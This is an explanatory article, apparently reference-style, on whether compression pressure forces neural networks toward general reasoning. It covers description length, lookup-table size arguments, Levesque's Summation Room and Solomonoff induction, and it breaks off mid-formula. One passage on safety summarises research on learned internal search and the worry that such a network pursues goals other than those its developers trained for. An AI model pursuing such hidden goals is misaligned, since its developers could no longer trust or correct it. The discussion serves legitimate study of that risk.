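# Compression Pressure: Whether Broad Competence Forces General Algorithms

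## The argument, its premises and its terms

Compression pressure is whatever pushes a learning system towards a shorter description of what it has learned. These systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large but fixed number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit the examples. The pressure can come from having too few parameters to store the examples one by one, or from regularization, a penalty on large parameter values during training. It can also come from simplicity bias, the tendency of a training method to find simple functions among those that fit the data.

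The idea that learning and compressing are close relatives goes back at least to 1964, when Ray Solomonoff suggested that the ultimate model of some data might be the shortest program that prints it. In discussions of advanced AI it has grown into an argument about what a widely competent system must contain:

1. The inputs that a broadly competent system must handle are too many to list.
2. The system has a finite number of parameters.
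3. So it must compress: it has to hold something shorter than the list of right answers.
4. Strong enough compression amounts to general reasoning.
5. So broad competence brings general reasoning with it.

Steps 1 and 2 are widely accepted. The input space is the set of all inputs a system may have to handle, which for a chatbot includes every question that anyone might type. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a recent language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) with 8 billion parameters, which take up about 32 gigabytes on disk. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), or about 7 terabytes. The parameters could not hold even that text word for word, let alone the answers to questions absent from it.

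Some form of step 3 then follows, but it doesn't specify how much the system must compress, and mild compression may have quite different effects from severe compression. Most of the disagreement is about step 4.

### Three ways to add two numbers

A lookup table for addition stores a separate entry for each pair of numbers it covers, such as 37 + 48 = 85, and computes nothing beyond finding the entry. A heuristic is a rule that is right, or nearly right, on part of the input space, such as "if one number ends in 7 and the other in 8, the sum ends in 5". A general algorithm is one procedure of fixed length that gives the right answer over the whole range of the task, such as column addition with carrying.

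Heuristics are much more powerful in combination. Besides the rule about last digits, a model could have a second rule that if one number is between 35 and 39 and the other is between 45 and 49, the sum is between 80 and 88. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the two rules together give exactly 85. A collection of many heuristics that jointly determine the answer is called a heuristic library, or in some papers a "bag of heuristics". There is evidence that language models do arithmetic in a similar way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) traced arithmetic inside language models to a sparse set of neurons, each of which responds to a numerical pattern in the input and promotes the corresponding answers.

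The library also compresses the table. Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 need 10,000 table entries, but 100 rules for last digits and 400 for ranges (20 blocks of five numbers on each side) cover all of them correctly. So a learner under some pressure to be brief could store twenty times fewer items and still have nothing that anyone would call an algorithm. For numbers up to 999, the table needs a million entries and this particular library about 40,000 rules, while column addition stays the same length.

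In practice, a program can combine a lookup table with a general algorithm. *ruling out lookup tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of each input-output pair and searches the list for a match. Its example of a hybrid is a program that reduces a number to its last digit, then looks up the square of that digit in a list of ten. Column addition is also a hybrid, since it relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums. The post doesn't count such a program as a lookup table because it still captures something true about the function for every input.

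Column addition is a general method, but only for addition. General reasoning is a procedure that works out answers to new kinds of problem, across tasks. A system could have faultless methods for adding numbers, sorting lists and conjugating French verbs and still lack it. Arguments for step 4 often confuse these two kinds of generality. Morris and colleagues note that a language model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that equation in training. That is good evidence of generalization within a task, but little evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

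To close the gap, the argument also needs the premise that the tasks have enough in common for one shared reasoner to be shorter than a collection of separate methods. Suppose each separate method takes 1,000 bits, while a shared reasoner takes a million bits plus 200 for each task's rules. The collection is shorter below 1,250 tasks, and the reasoner is shorter above that. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and much of the dispute depends on guesses about them.

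The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* distinguishes skill from reasoning differently. It describes a trained model as a kind of static database and says such models struggle with novelty because they are fixed once training ends. But being fixed cannot be the whole explanation, because the written instructions for column addition are also fixed, and they work for sums that nobody has ever written down.

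### Counting bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code. A lossless code, such as ZIP, allows exact recovery of the original, while a lossy one, such as JPEG, discards detail. A network smaller than its training data can only store that data lossily, but most of the mathematics behind the argument concerns lossless codes.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly quotes the whole string, so the program is about as long as the string. This is because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings,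 so at most one string in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. For a random string, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so a real learner can at best approximate it. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a short program that takes a century counts as simpler than a longer one that finishes at once. A network, however, has to produce its output within a fixed amount of computation.

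The minimum description length principle, or MDL, is a practical substitute. In its simplest version it uses a two-part code: among the candidate hypotheses $H$ for some data $D$, prefer the one that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Here are three descriptions of the repeating string:

| Description of 0001 0001 0001 … | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
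|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit is a fair coin toss | about 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One bit in four is a 1, in no particular order | 14 | 8,113 | 8,127 |
| Print 0001, 2,500 times | about 344 | 0 | about 344 |

The 14 bits encode the number of 1s, and the 344 bits are the loop's 43 characters at eight bits each. For the coin-toss string, no rule chosen in advance is likely to beat the top row. The middle row is a heuristic that is true of the repeating string and saves almost a fifth of the bits, but it misses the repetition. Whether a learner gets from the middle row to the bottom one depends on what it can express and find. The digits of π are a clearer example. A short program generates them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but a learner that cannot discover such a program will need about 3.3 bits per digit, as if they were random.

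The two-part code also connects lossy storage to lossless coding. The first part is the network, and the second is a list of corrections that would restore the data exactly. A network in use doesn't have this list, so it is wrong, or at least less sure than it should be, wherever it would have needed a correction.

### Why predicting and compressing are the same operation

A symbol that a model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to transmit, so a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Arithmetic coding achieves this almost exactly. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the word AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next letter a slice as wide as its probability. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the slice from 0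 to 0.45. The model then gives I, after A, a probability of 0.6, so the encoder keeps six tenths of that slice, from 0.09 to 0.36. The remaining width, 0.27, is the product of the two probabilities. Pointing to a slice of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits, here 1.9, which is the sum of the bits for A (1.15) and I (0.74). A receiver with the same model retraces the steps and recovers the text.

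Write $p_t$ for the probability that the model gave to the symbol in place $t$ of a text, after reading everything before it. A text of $n$ symbols then costs

$$-(\log_2 p_1 + \log_2 p_2 + \dots + \log_2 p_n) \text{ bits}.$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimize when they train a language model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) derives the same identity and concludes that learning to compress well is equivalent to language modelling. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) also starts from it. The identity also works in reverse. If appending a symbol makes a compressed file 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that symbol a probability of one eighth. Delétang and colleagues used this to turn the file compressor gzip into a crude text generator.

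The addition example shows how better prediction saves bits. Two numbers from 0 to 99 have 199 possible sums, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over them needs 7.6 bits to encode the answer to 37 + 48. The rule about last digits leaves 20 candidates, which takes 4.3 bits. The range rule alone leaves nine, which takes 3.2 bits, and the two rules together leave only the answer, which takes none. Column addition and the lookup table also need zero bits for the answer. But the table holds 10,000 answers of 7.6 bits each, or about 76,000 bits, as many as it would take to send the answers with no model. The bits have moved from one part of the code to the other, and the total is no smaller.

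The loss does not distinguish these three, because it measures only the data part of the code. Language models do train on a compression objective, as is often said, but that objective covers only half of what the argument needs. Pressure on the other half, the size of the model, has to come from the parameter limit, regularization or simplicity bias.

Delétang and colleagues' results for one gigabyte of English Wikipedia show how much the model part can matter. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed the file to 8.9% of its original size, against 32.3% for gzip. Counting the parameters at two bytes each raised Llama 2's total to 1,409%, about fourteen times the original size. This is a harsh test for a model trained on far more than one gigabyte, and the parameters would add a smaller percentage to a larger file. Still, "compresses well" has no fixed meaning until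 someone states what data the model has to account for.

### How much compression step 3 demands

The amount of data changes which model gives the shortest total description. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to neural networks. The number of bits needed to describe a model is fixed, while the extra bits due to imperfect prediction grow in proportion to the number of examples. In one of the paper's illustrations, a classifier sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. It can rely on the bird's anatomy or on whether there is water in the background, which is simpler and usually right.

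Suppose, for illustration, that the background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes a tenth of a bit per photograph, while the anatomical rule takes 10,000 bits and wastes none. Below 90,000 photographs, the background rule gives the shorter total, so an ideal compressor would choose it. Marty and colleagues added misleading colours and watermarks to images of handwritten digits and found that networks moved between features much as this calculation predicts. They also describe the opposite extreme, where there is so much data that a complicated model exploiting every local cue beats the robust rule.

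Increasing the compression pressure may not get the argument from step 3 to step 4. The shortest description of a limited set of examples can be a shortcut, and a strong preference for short models then favors that shortcut. The argument is stronger if the data are both plentiful and varied, so that shortcuts keep failing. Its defenders can fairly reply that shortcuts do keep failing when a model must be broadly competent.

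What counts as "short" also depends on the code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. For a neural network, the architecture and the training method play the role of the code, so a function that takes one line in a programming language may have a long description in a network, and vice versa.

### The four positions, and what hangs on them

The weakest claim is that size limits rule out lookup tables. A program that gives right answers on more inputs than a table of its length could hold must be computing something, though not necessarily the intended function. A stronger claim is that compression is intelligence, so a better compressor is, to that extent, a better reasoner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that compression favours internal search,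 because instructions for searching can be much shorter than the behaviour they produce. In internal search, a trained network generates candidate answers or plans and picks the one that scores best. The last position is that a compressed library of heuristics is enough. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* tentatively extends this to artificial general intelligence, with the caveat that a bag of unlimited size is compatible with any behaviour.

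These positions disagree about whether a system trained for wide competence must contain a unified reasoner, one procedure that it applies to every problem. Expectations on this question have shifted. According to a September 2025 article in Quanta Magazine, the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah took it as obvious that large language models contained a small-scale model of external reality, but the evidence so far pointed to many disconnected rules of thumb. That evidence came from the models researchers had been able to examine by then, and it does not settle what stronger pressure or broader training would produce.

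The answer matters for safety in at least two ways. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a network which searches internally may search for something other than what its developers trained it to achieve. They suggest that many narrow AI services, each with a restricted task, might offer the abilities of a general system without this danger. If step 5 is right, narrowness is a safeguard that developers give up whenever they train one system to do everything. If a heuristic library is enough, they could have the breadth without the reasoner, but they would need to know which inputs the library's rules don't cover. For example, the library that adds every pair of numbers up to 99 has a rule for the last digit of 100 + 37, but none of its range rules covers 100, so it cannot distinguish 137 from 37.

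## How large a lookup table would have to be

The claim that size limits rule out lookup tables rests mostly on counting, so it is the easiest of the four positions to check. It grew out of a dispute about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass by storing a well-chosen reply to everything a judge might type, yet few people would say that it was thinking.

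The philosopher Ned Block turned this remark into a full argument in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. In a variant, the programmers store a tree with a branch for every remark the judge could make. Each branch holds one reply (perhaps the one that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given) and then branches again for every possible next remark. Block concluded that such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". In his view, intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers.

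Block knew that the table would be absurdly large, but his point was about what is possible in principle, so an imaginary machine was enough. He did suggest that the machine might be physically possible if matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible. The compression argument is about systems that people can build, so there the size of the table is the main issue.

### When the universe is too small

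Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point and looks for the weakest assumption about physics that would still exclude the machine. He first considers how to infer a general ability from a few good conversations. Suppose a system has this ability if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. A judge draws $k$ sequences at random, and the system responds sensibly to three quarters of them. A system without the ability would do this well with probability below $e^{-k/16}$, which is about one in 500 for 100 tests and one in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.

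The tests have to be a random sample for this to work. If the judge keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared, the transcript looks just as good but provides no evidence about other topics. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". A benchmark whose questions are also in a model's training data has the same problem.

A machine that has memorized answers to the judge's particular questions needs storage proportional to their length. Memorizing answers to half of all possible questions takes far more, because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with length. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. A table for texts of $n$ characters therefore needs on the order of $2^n$ entries.

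To find out when this becomes impossible, Shieber estimates how many bits the universe could hold:

1. Space seems to have a smallest usable length of about $10^{-35}$ metres. Storing anything on a finer scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit for each cube of that width makes $10^{105}$ bits per cubic metre.
2. The universe is about 15 billion years old, on his figure. The region that could affect any one place is therefore smaller than a cube 15 billion light years across, or about $10^{79}$ cubic metres.
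3. Multiplying the two gives $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$.

A table with one bit per entry fills that space when $2^n = 10^{200}$, that is, when $n$ is about 664. Shieber rounds this to 670 characters, or about 140 words, and calls it the critical length. At a normal speaking rate it is less than a minute of conversation. He also considers other estimates of the storage, and the answer changes very little:

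| Storage in the universe | Basis | Critical length in characters | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{90}$ bits | Seth Lloyd's count of distinct quantum states | 299 | 60 |
| $10^{120}$ bits | The holographic principle, which limits storage by surface area | 399 | 80 |
| $10^{200}$ bits | One bit per smallest cube, rounded up | 664 | 133 |
| $10^{1200}$ bits | Allowance for an error of a thousand orders of magnitude | 3,986 | 797 |

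The holographic limit holds however finely matter can be divided, so it also answers Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter.

The 8-billion-parameter language model in the previous section takes up about 32 gigabytes, or $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ bits. The same calculation gives it a critical length of about 38 characters, or roughly eight words. A table with one bit of answer for every plausible eight-word English message would fill the whole file, and people routinely type longer messages.

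Shieber concludes that a system that fits inside the universe and keeps passing random tests beyond the critical length cannot be working from memorized answers. He adds that this does not make the Turing test a sufficient criterion for intelligence, because it only removes Block's argument against the test, and some other argument might succeed.

### Tricks, and the question of who fills the table

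Block thought that clever programming might shrink the table. The programmers could limit its vocabulary, or let Aunt Bertha become confused or ramble regardless of what the judge said, so that many branches could share the same continuation. McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, proposes three ground rules for this discussion, one of which forbids such tricks by requiring the table to be exhaustive.

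In one example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Michio, Fred and every other name. A programmer could instead store the name and merge these branches into one. This saves a great deal of space, but the program then keeps track of a fact about the conversation, which a table never does.

In the 2013 preprint of his paper, McDermott estimates how much space the tricks would have to save. With 95 typable characters, there are about $7.3 \times 10^{988}$ possible messages of 500 characters. Almost all of them are gibberish, so he restricts the judge to 10,000 common words, a few invented words and some punctuation. That still leaves about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ messages at a single point in the conversation. For an interview of about fifty exchanges, he estimates that the whole tree has roughly $10^{17,500}$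 nodes, although multiplying out his own figure gives closer to $10^{18,350}$. A few tricks would not noticeably reduce a number this large. McDermott thinks that finding enough tricks to bring the program down to a practical size would amount to solving the hard research problems of artificial intelligence. His argument is persuasive for a small number of tricks, but a trained network could have millions of them, and nobody has to write them by hand.

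McDermott's other two rules concern where the entries come from. First, sentient beings must not have produced the table by acting out every conversation, because it would then be a recording of their thoughts. Second, researchers must leave open the possibility of a computational model of the human mind, at least apart from subjective experience. An automatic procedure could turn such a model into a table by working out all its replies in advance. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credit to the model, since the table is only an "optimized" version of it. One could reply that the thinking took place when the procedure ran, and that the table only records the results.

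The universe could not hold the giant table, but the table's Kolmogorov complexity is small because the model plus instructions for listing its replies is a short description of it. A small system could produce any single entry by running the model. Because the system cannot store every answer in advance, it has to compute at least some of them when it needs them.

### Twenty numbers on a page

Addition is easier to analyse than conversation, because nobody knows what a compact program for conversation would look like. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque uses addition to answer a thought experiment by John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a room with a book of instructions for answering messages in Chinese. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, yet he understands none of the messages. Levesque's Summation Room contains a person who can't add, but who receives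 lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to send back the sum of each list.

Book A is a lookup table for sums of twenty ten-digit numbers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach the sum, which has at most 12 digits. Levesque and Searle would agree that this person isn't adding. But Book A has $10^{200}$ entries, and by Levesque's count the universe has about $10^{100}$ atoms, so each atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ numbers. A partial table doesn't help much. If it covered $10^{20}$ of the lists, the chance of finding a randomly chosen list in it would be one in $10^{180}$.

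Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a 10 × 10 table of one-digit sums and four short procedures:

- The first procedure looks up two digits in the table.
- The second adds a single digit to a three-digit number by using the table three times. To add 7 to 048, for example, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, then looks up the 1 and the 4 and finds 05, then looks up the two remaining zeros and finds 00. The last digits of the three results, in reverse order, give 055.
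- The third applies the second repeatedly, to add up a whole column of twenty digits.
- The fourth works through the columns from right to left. It writes down the last digit of each column's total and carries the rest to the next column.

Levesque argues that a person who memorizes this pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the symbols are numbers.

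Both books contain a table, but Levesque distinguishes them by whether the procedure extends easily to lists and numbers of any length, not by the size of the table. The pamphlet needs perhaps one more page for that, while Book A would need a new set of entries for each additional length. In Book C, a device stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, which takes $10^{20}$ entries, and the person uses it once for each number on the list while keeping track of the carries. Levesque counts this as adding too. It is column addition in base ten billion, with a very large table of one-digit sums. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single use of the device would give the answer, and he would no longer say that the person was adding.

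Levesque then goes further and argues that a person who cannot look up the answer has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If the procedure works for any list of numbers, or needs only trivial changes to do so, he says we would call it addition, however strange it looked. This is convincing for addition, but it depends mostly on the condition that the procedure must work for any list. A procedure that is right on nine lists out of ten is also far too small to be a table, and Levesque gives no reason to call it addition. Shieber's test is much more lenient. It only requires sensible responses to more than half of the possible conversations, so a system that fails in some regions of the input space could pass.

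Levesque admits that at present we can only "wave our hands" about the Chinese book. He argues that if nobody can fake the sum of twenty numbers, it is hard to believe that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation, which is far more complicated. Faking here means producing the right output without the corresponding ability. This is a very strong argument against a lookup table. It is weaker against a mixture of partial methods, because a conversation has many acceptable replies at each point, while a sum has only one correct answer.

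### Tables that fit

The size limit only matters when the input space is large, and for many tasks it isn't. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 is at most 1,998, which takes 11 bits. A table for all such sums has a million entries, so it takes up 11 million bits, or about 1.4 megabytes. Every large language model has room for that. The table grows quickly with the length of the numbers:

| Task | Entries | Bits per sum | Size of the table |
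|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers up to 999 | $10^6$ | 11 | 1.4 megabytes |
| Two numbers up to 9,999 | $10^8$ | 15 | 190 megabytes |
| Two numbers up to 99,999 | $10^{10}$ | 18 | 23 gigabytes |
| Two numbers up to 999,999 | $10^{12}$ | 21 | 2.6 terabytes |
| Two ten-digit numbers | $10^{20}$ | 35 | about 440 million terabytes |
| Twenty ten-digit numbers | $10^{200}$ | 38 | about $5 \times 10^{200}$ bytes |

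For a 32-gigabyte model, the limit falls between five-digit and six-digit numbers. The five-digit table would fit but take up about 70% of the file. These sizes are the best case for the table, since they assume that a network can use every bit of its parameters for storage. Measurements of real networks give a much lower capacity.

The size limit does not show how a model adds three-digit numbers correctly, because a table of those sums would easily fit. A more useful test is to remove some sums from the training data and ask the model for them later. A network that only memorizes would have no entry for the missing sums, so a correct answer counts against a pure table. However, this test requires control over the training data, or at least a way to search it, while the size argument requires only the length of the program and the number of inputs it handles.

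### A lower bound for a given program

The LessWrong post that defines a lookup table as a stored list of input-output pairs also works out how short such a program could be. Suppose the table has $m$ entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let $n_i$ be the number of times that the $i$-th distinct entry occurs. The program may replace each entry by a shorter codeword, as a file compressor would, as long as it can still tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. The best possible code gives that entry $\log_2(m/n_i)$ bits, so the table takes up at least

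$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{m}{n_i} \text{ bits}.$$

A program that gives the right output for every tested input can't be just a table of the tested cases if it is shorter than such a table would have to be. In the post's example, a program of a million bits seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a table of $m$ strings needs $\log_2 m$ bits for each one, and the total reaches a million when $m$ is about 63,000. Each tested case has two strings, an input and an output, so about 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out the table. The method doesn't use any physics, and it works for programs of ordinary size.

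The result depends on the definition, however. For sums of numbers from 0 to 999, the formula gives a minimum of about 4 megabytes, nearly three times the 1.4 megabytes in the table above. The smaller version avoids the limit by using the two numbers to calculate where the answer is stored, so it doesn't need to store the inputs. One commenter on the post noted that, more generally, a program could shorten its input with a simple calculation before looking it up. The commenter suggested that the number of distinct outputs gives a safer bound, and the post's writer agreed that this is what matters if one wants to exclude tables from every part of a program. That bound is much weaker, because the million pairs of numbers up to 999 have only 1,999 different sums.

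Other commenters objected to the distinction itself. One described calculating a function as a very good way of compressing its lookup table, and added that almost all real programs mix the two. Another mentioned a program that can check an answer but can't work one out, so it tries every candidate in turn. This is neither a table nor a direct calculation, and it is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by internal search. The writer replied that the difference still matters for prediction, because two systems may agree on every input so far, and knowing how they work helps to tell which will fail when the inputs change. That seems right, but making such predictions takes more information than the bound provides, since the bound doesn't even show that the program computes the intended function.

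### What could replace the table

Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, supposes that two people would never exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits before deciding that the other was conscious. A table of all such exchanges is finite, so a computer could in principle use one to pass the same test, and anyone who thinks computers can't pass it has to base the argument on the resources required. The important distinction is between resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the size of the table does, and resources that grow only as a polynomial, such as the square of the length.

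One could conjecture that no computer can do much better than the table. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this conjecture, and it is false if the brain is itself an efficient computer. He also sees little hope of proving it, since mathematicians can't yet prove much better-defined conjectures of this kind.

If the conjecture is false, some compact program exists, and many of Searle's critics argue that to be so small it would need representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning, and what Aaronson calls "all sorts of other internal furniture" that we expect in a mind. This is an older form of step 4 of the compression argument. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but declines to say whether compactness makes a program sentient. The more modest claim about reasoning is also unproven. The counting arguments show that the table is too big,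 but they don't determine how the smaller programs work.

Some small programs also pass for the wrong reasons. Shieber describes a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have a sensible conversation, though the program neither stores answers nor reasons about them. A network working alone can't relay messages this way, but it can use partial rules, and no counting argument rules those out.

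Even if a compact reasoning program exists, a learner may not find it. Aaronson reports that the mathematician Gil Kalai suggested an efficient program for the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find. In that case, training would have to produce something else that fits the training data.

For the Summation Room, a 32-gigabyte model is about $10^{190}$ times too small to hold Book A and millions of times larger than it needs to be to hold Book B. The size limit therefore rules out Book A, but the model could still hold Book B, or a table for short numbers together with a great many rules that are right for some of the longer ones.

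## The claim that compression is intelligence

Counting can rule out the table, but it doesn't show what a system has instead. People who hold that compression is intelligence claim that whatever the system has is intelligent to the extent that it is short. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who funds a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, gives a bold version of this claim in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*: "Lossless compression implies AI, but lossy compression doesn't." He argues that a better compressor is a better predictor, that predicting one's environment well is key to acting well in it, and that intelligence means acting well in many environments, and each step has serious mathematics behind it.

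### Betting on short programs

Intelligence tests often ask how a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8 continues. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, $2k$. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a calculation.

Imagine a universal computer, which can run any program, and feed it random bits by tossing a coin. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of $l$ bits is $2^{-l}$. Solomonoff's prior for a string $x$ is the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$:

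$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-l(p)}$$

The sum runs over every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $l(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. It leaves out programs that only add bits to the end of another program in the sum, so nothing counts twice. If the rule $2k$ took 20 bits and the longer formula took 60, the shorter one would get about a trillion times the weight. To predict what comes next, one keeps the programs that fit the data so far and, for each possible continuation, adds up the weights of the programs that produce it. The probability that $x$ continues with $y$ is $M(xy)/M(x)$. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

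It has a remarkable guarantee. Suppose the data come from a source $\mu$, which gives the string $x$ a probability of $\mu(x)$, and the shortest program that computes these probabilities has $K(\mu)$ bits. The sum then includes programs that begin with that description of the source, and together they contribute at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, apart from a constant factor that depends on the computer. Taking logarithms gives

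$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu),$$

plus a constant. The left side is the number of bits that Solomonoff's predictor needs for $x$. The first term on the right is what someone who knew the source from the start would need. Not knowing the source therefore costs about $K(\mu)$ bits in total, however long the data are. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this comes to about a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. Nobody can run the method, because no program can work out the sum, but it shows that a preference for short programs is enough to learn any source that a computer could simulate.

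### A score for agents

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would also apply to machines. After comparing many definitions by psychologists, they settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an environment $\mu$ sends an agent $\pi$ an observation and a reward at each step, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and is rewarded if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads will show 81% of the time, and a good agent should learn to guess two.

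The agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent $\pi$ can expect in the environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. An environment whose shortest description is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest description is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

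There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, even though that preference sometimes leads to bad results. In another of their examples, a questioner gives the player a $10 note each time the player says yes, but plans to shoot the player for saying it in the thirteenth round. They still regard yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

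Hutter's agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It combines Solomonoff induction with the standard theory of rational choice, according to *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023). AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, taking its future actions into account. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so, but the measure is only a theoretical definition and can't be used to test real agents directly.

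The score also depends on which universal computer defines $K$. Switching to another computer changes $K$ by no more than a constant, but the constant is in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change the weight of an environment by a factor of about $10^{30}$. A computer with a built-in instruction for chess would make chess one of the most important environments in the score. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* treats the choice as harmless because the change in $K$ is bounded, and fixes one computer. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial", which seems closer to the truth.

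### Text as the test

Matt Mahoney, who started a benchmark for text compressors in 2006, applies the idea to language. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that people would write the string $s$. A machine that could compute $P$ would answer a question $q$ by giving each possible answer $a$ the probability

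$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)},$$

where $qa$ is the question followed by the answer. If the question takes 40 bits to encode, and the question and answer together take 41, the answer has a probability of one half. The machine would then answer exactly as people do, so a judge would have nothing to go on. Mahoney at first assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same $P$. He then argues that dropping this assumption only helps the machine, because a judge expects people to differ a little. His *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* concludes that optimal compression is actually harder than the Turing test, since a machine can also win when the judge has a poor idea of how people answer.

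People understand text very well but are very bad at compressing it, which might seem to contradict the claim that compression is intelligence. Mahoney replies that people can do the hard part of compression, which is knowing, for example, that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". A decoder also has to reproduce exactly the same probabilities a second time. This is easy for a computer, but people can't do it because neurons are noisy and people learn and forget.

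The argument works for a machine that uses $P$ exactly, but it is much weaker for one that only approximates it. At one bit per character, a page of 1,000 characters takes about 1,000 bits. If the page includes the sum of two numbers up to 99, a model that gives every possible sum equal probability needs an extra 7.6 bits, so a compressor could be within 1% of ideal on such pages without being able to add. The ideal model would also repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them. Mahoney writes that it is not known whether his benchmark will lead to AI.

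### Two files in one archive

Mahoney's argument is about one kind of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used compression to explain why learning from one kind of data helps with another. He did so in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley about unsupervised learning, in which a system trains on data without labelled answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports on the talk, and the forum post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* reproduces a transcript. Developers train a network to predict raw text but want it to do other things, such as translate or answer questions. Sutskever found it mysterious that optimizing for one objective should help with a different one.

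He asked his audience to imagine two files. $X$ is a large collection of raw data, and $Y$ is the data for the task that matters. A good enough compressor that receives both files together will use patterns in $X$ to shorten $Y$. With the shortest possible programs, the saving is

$$K(X) + K(Y) - K(X, Y),$$

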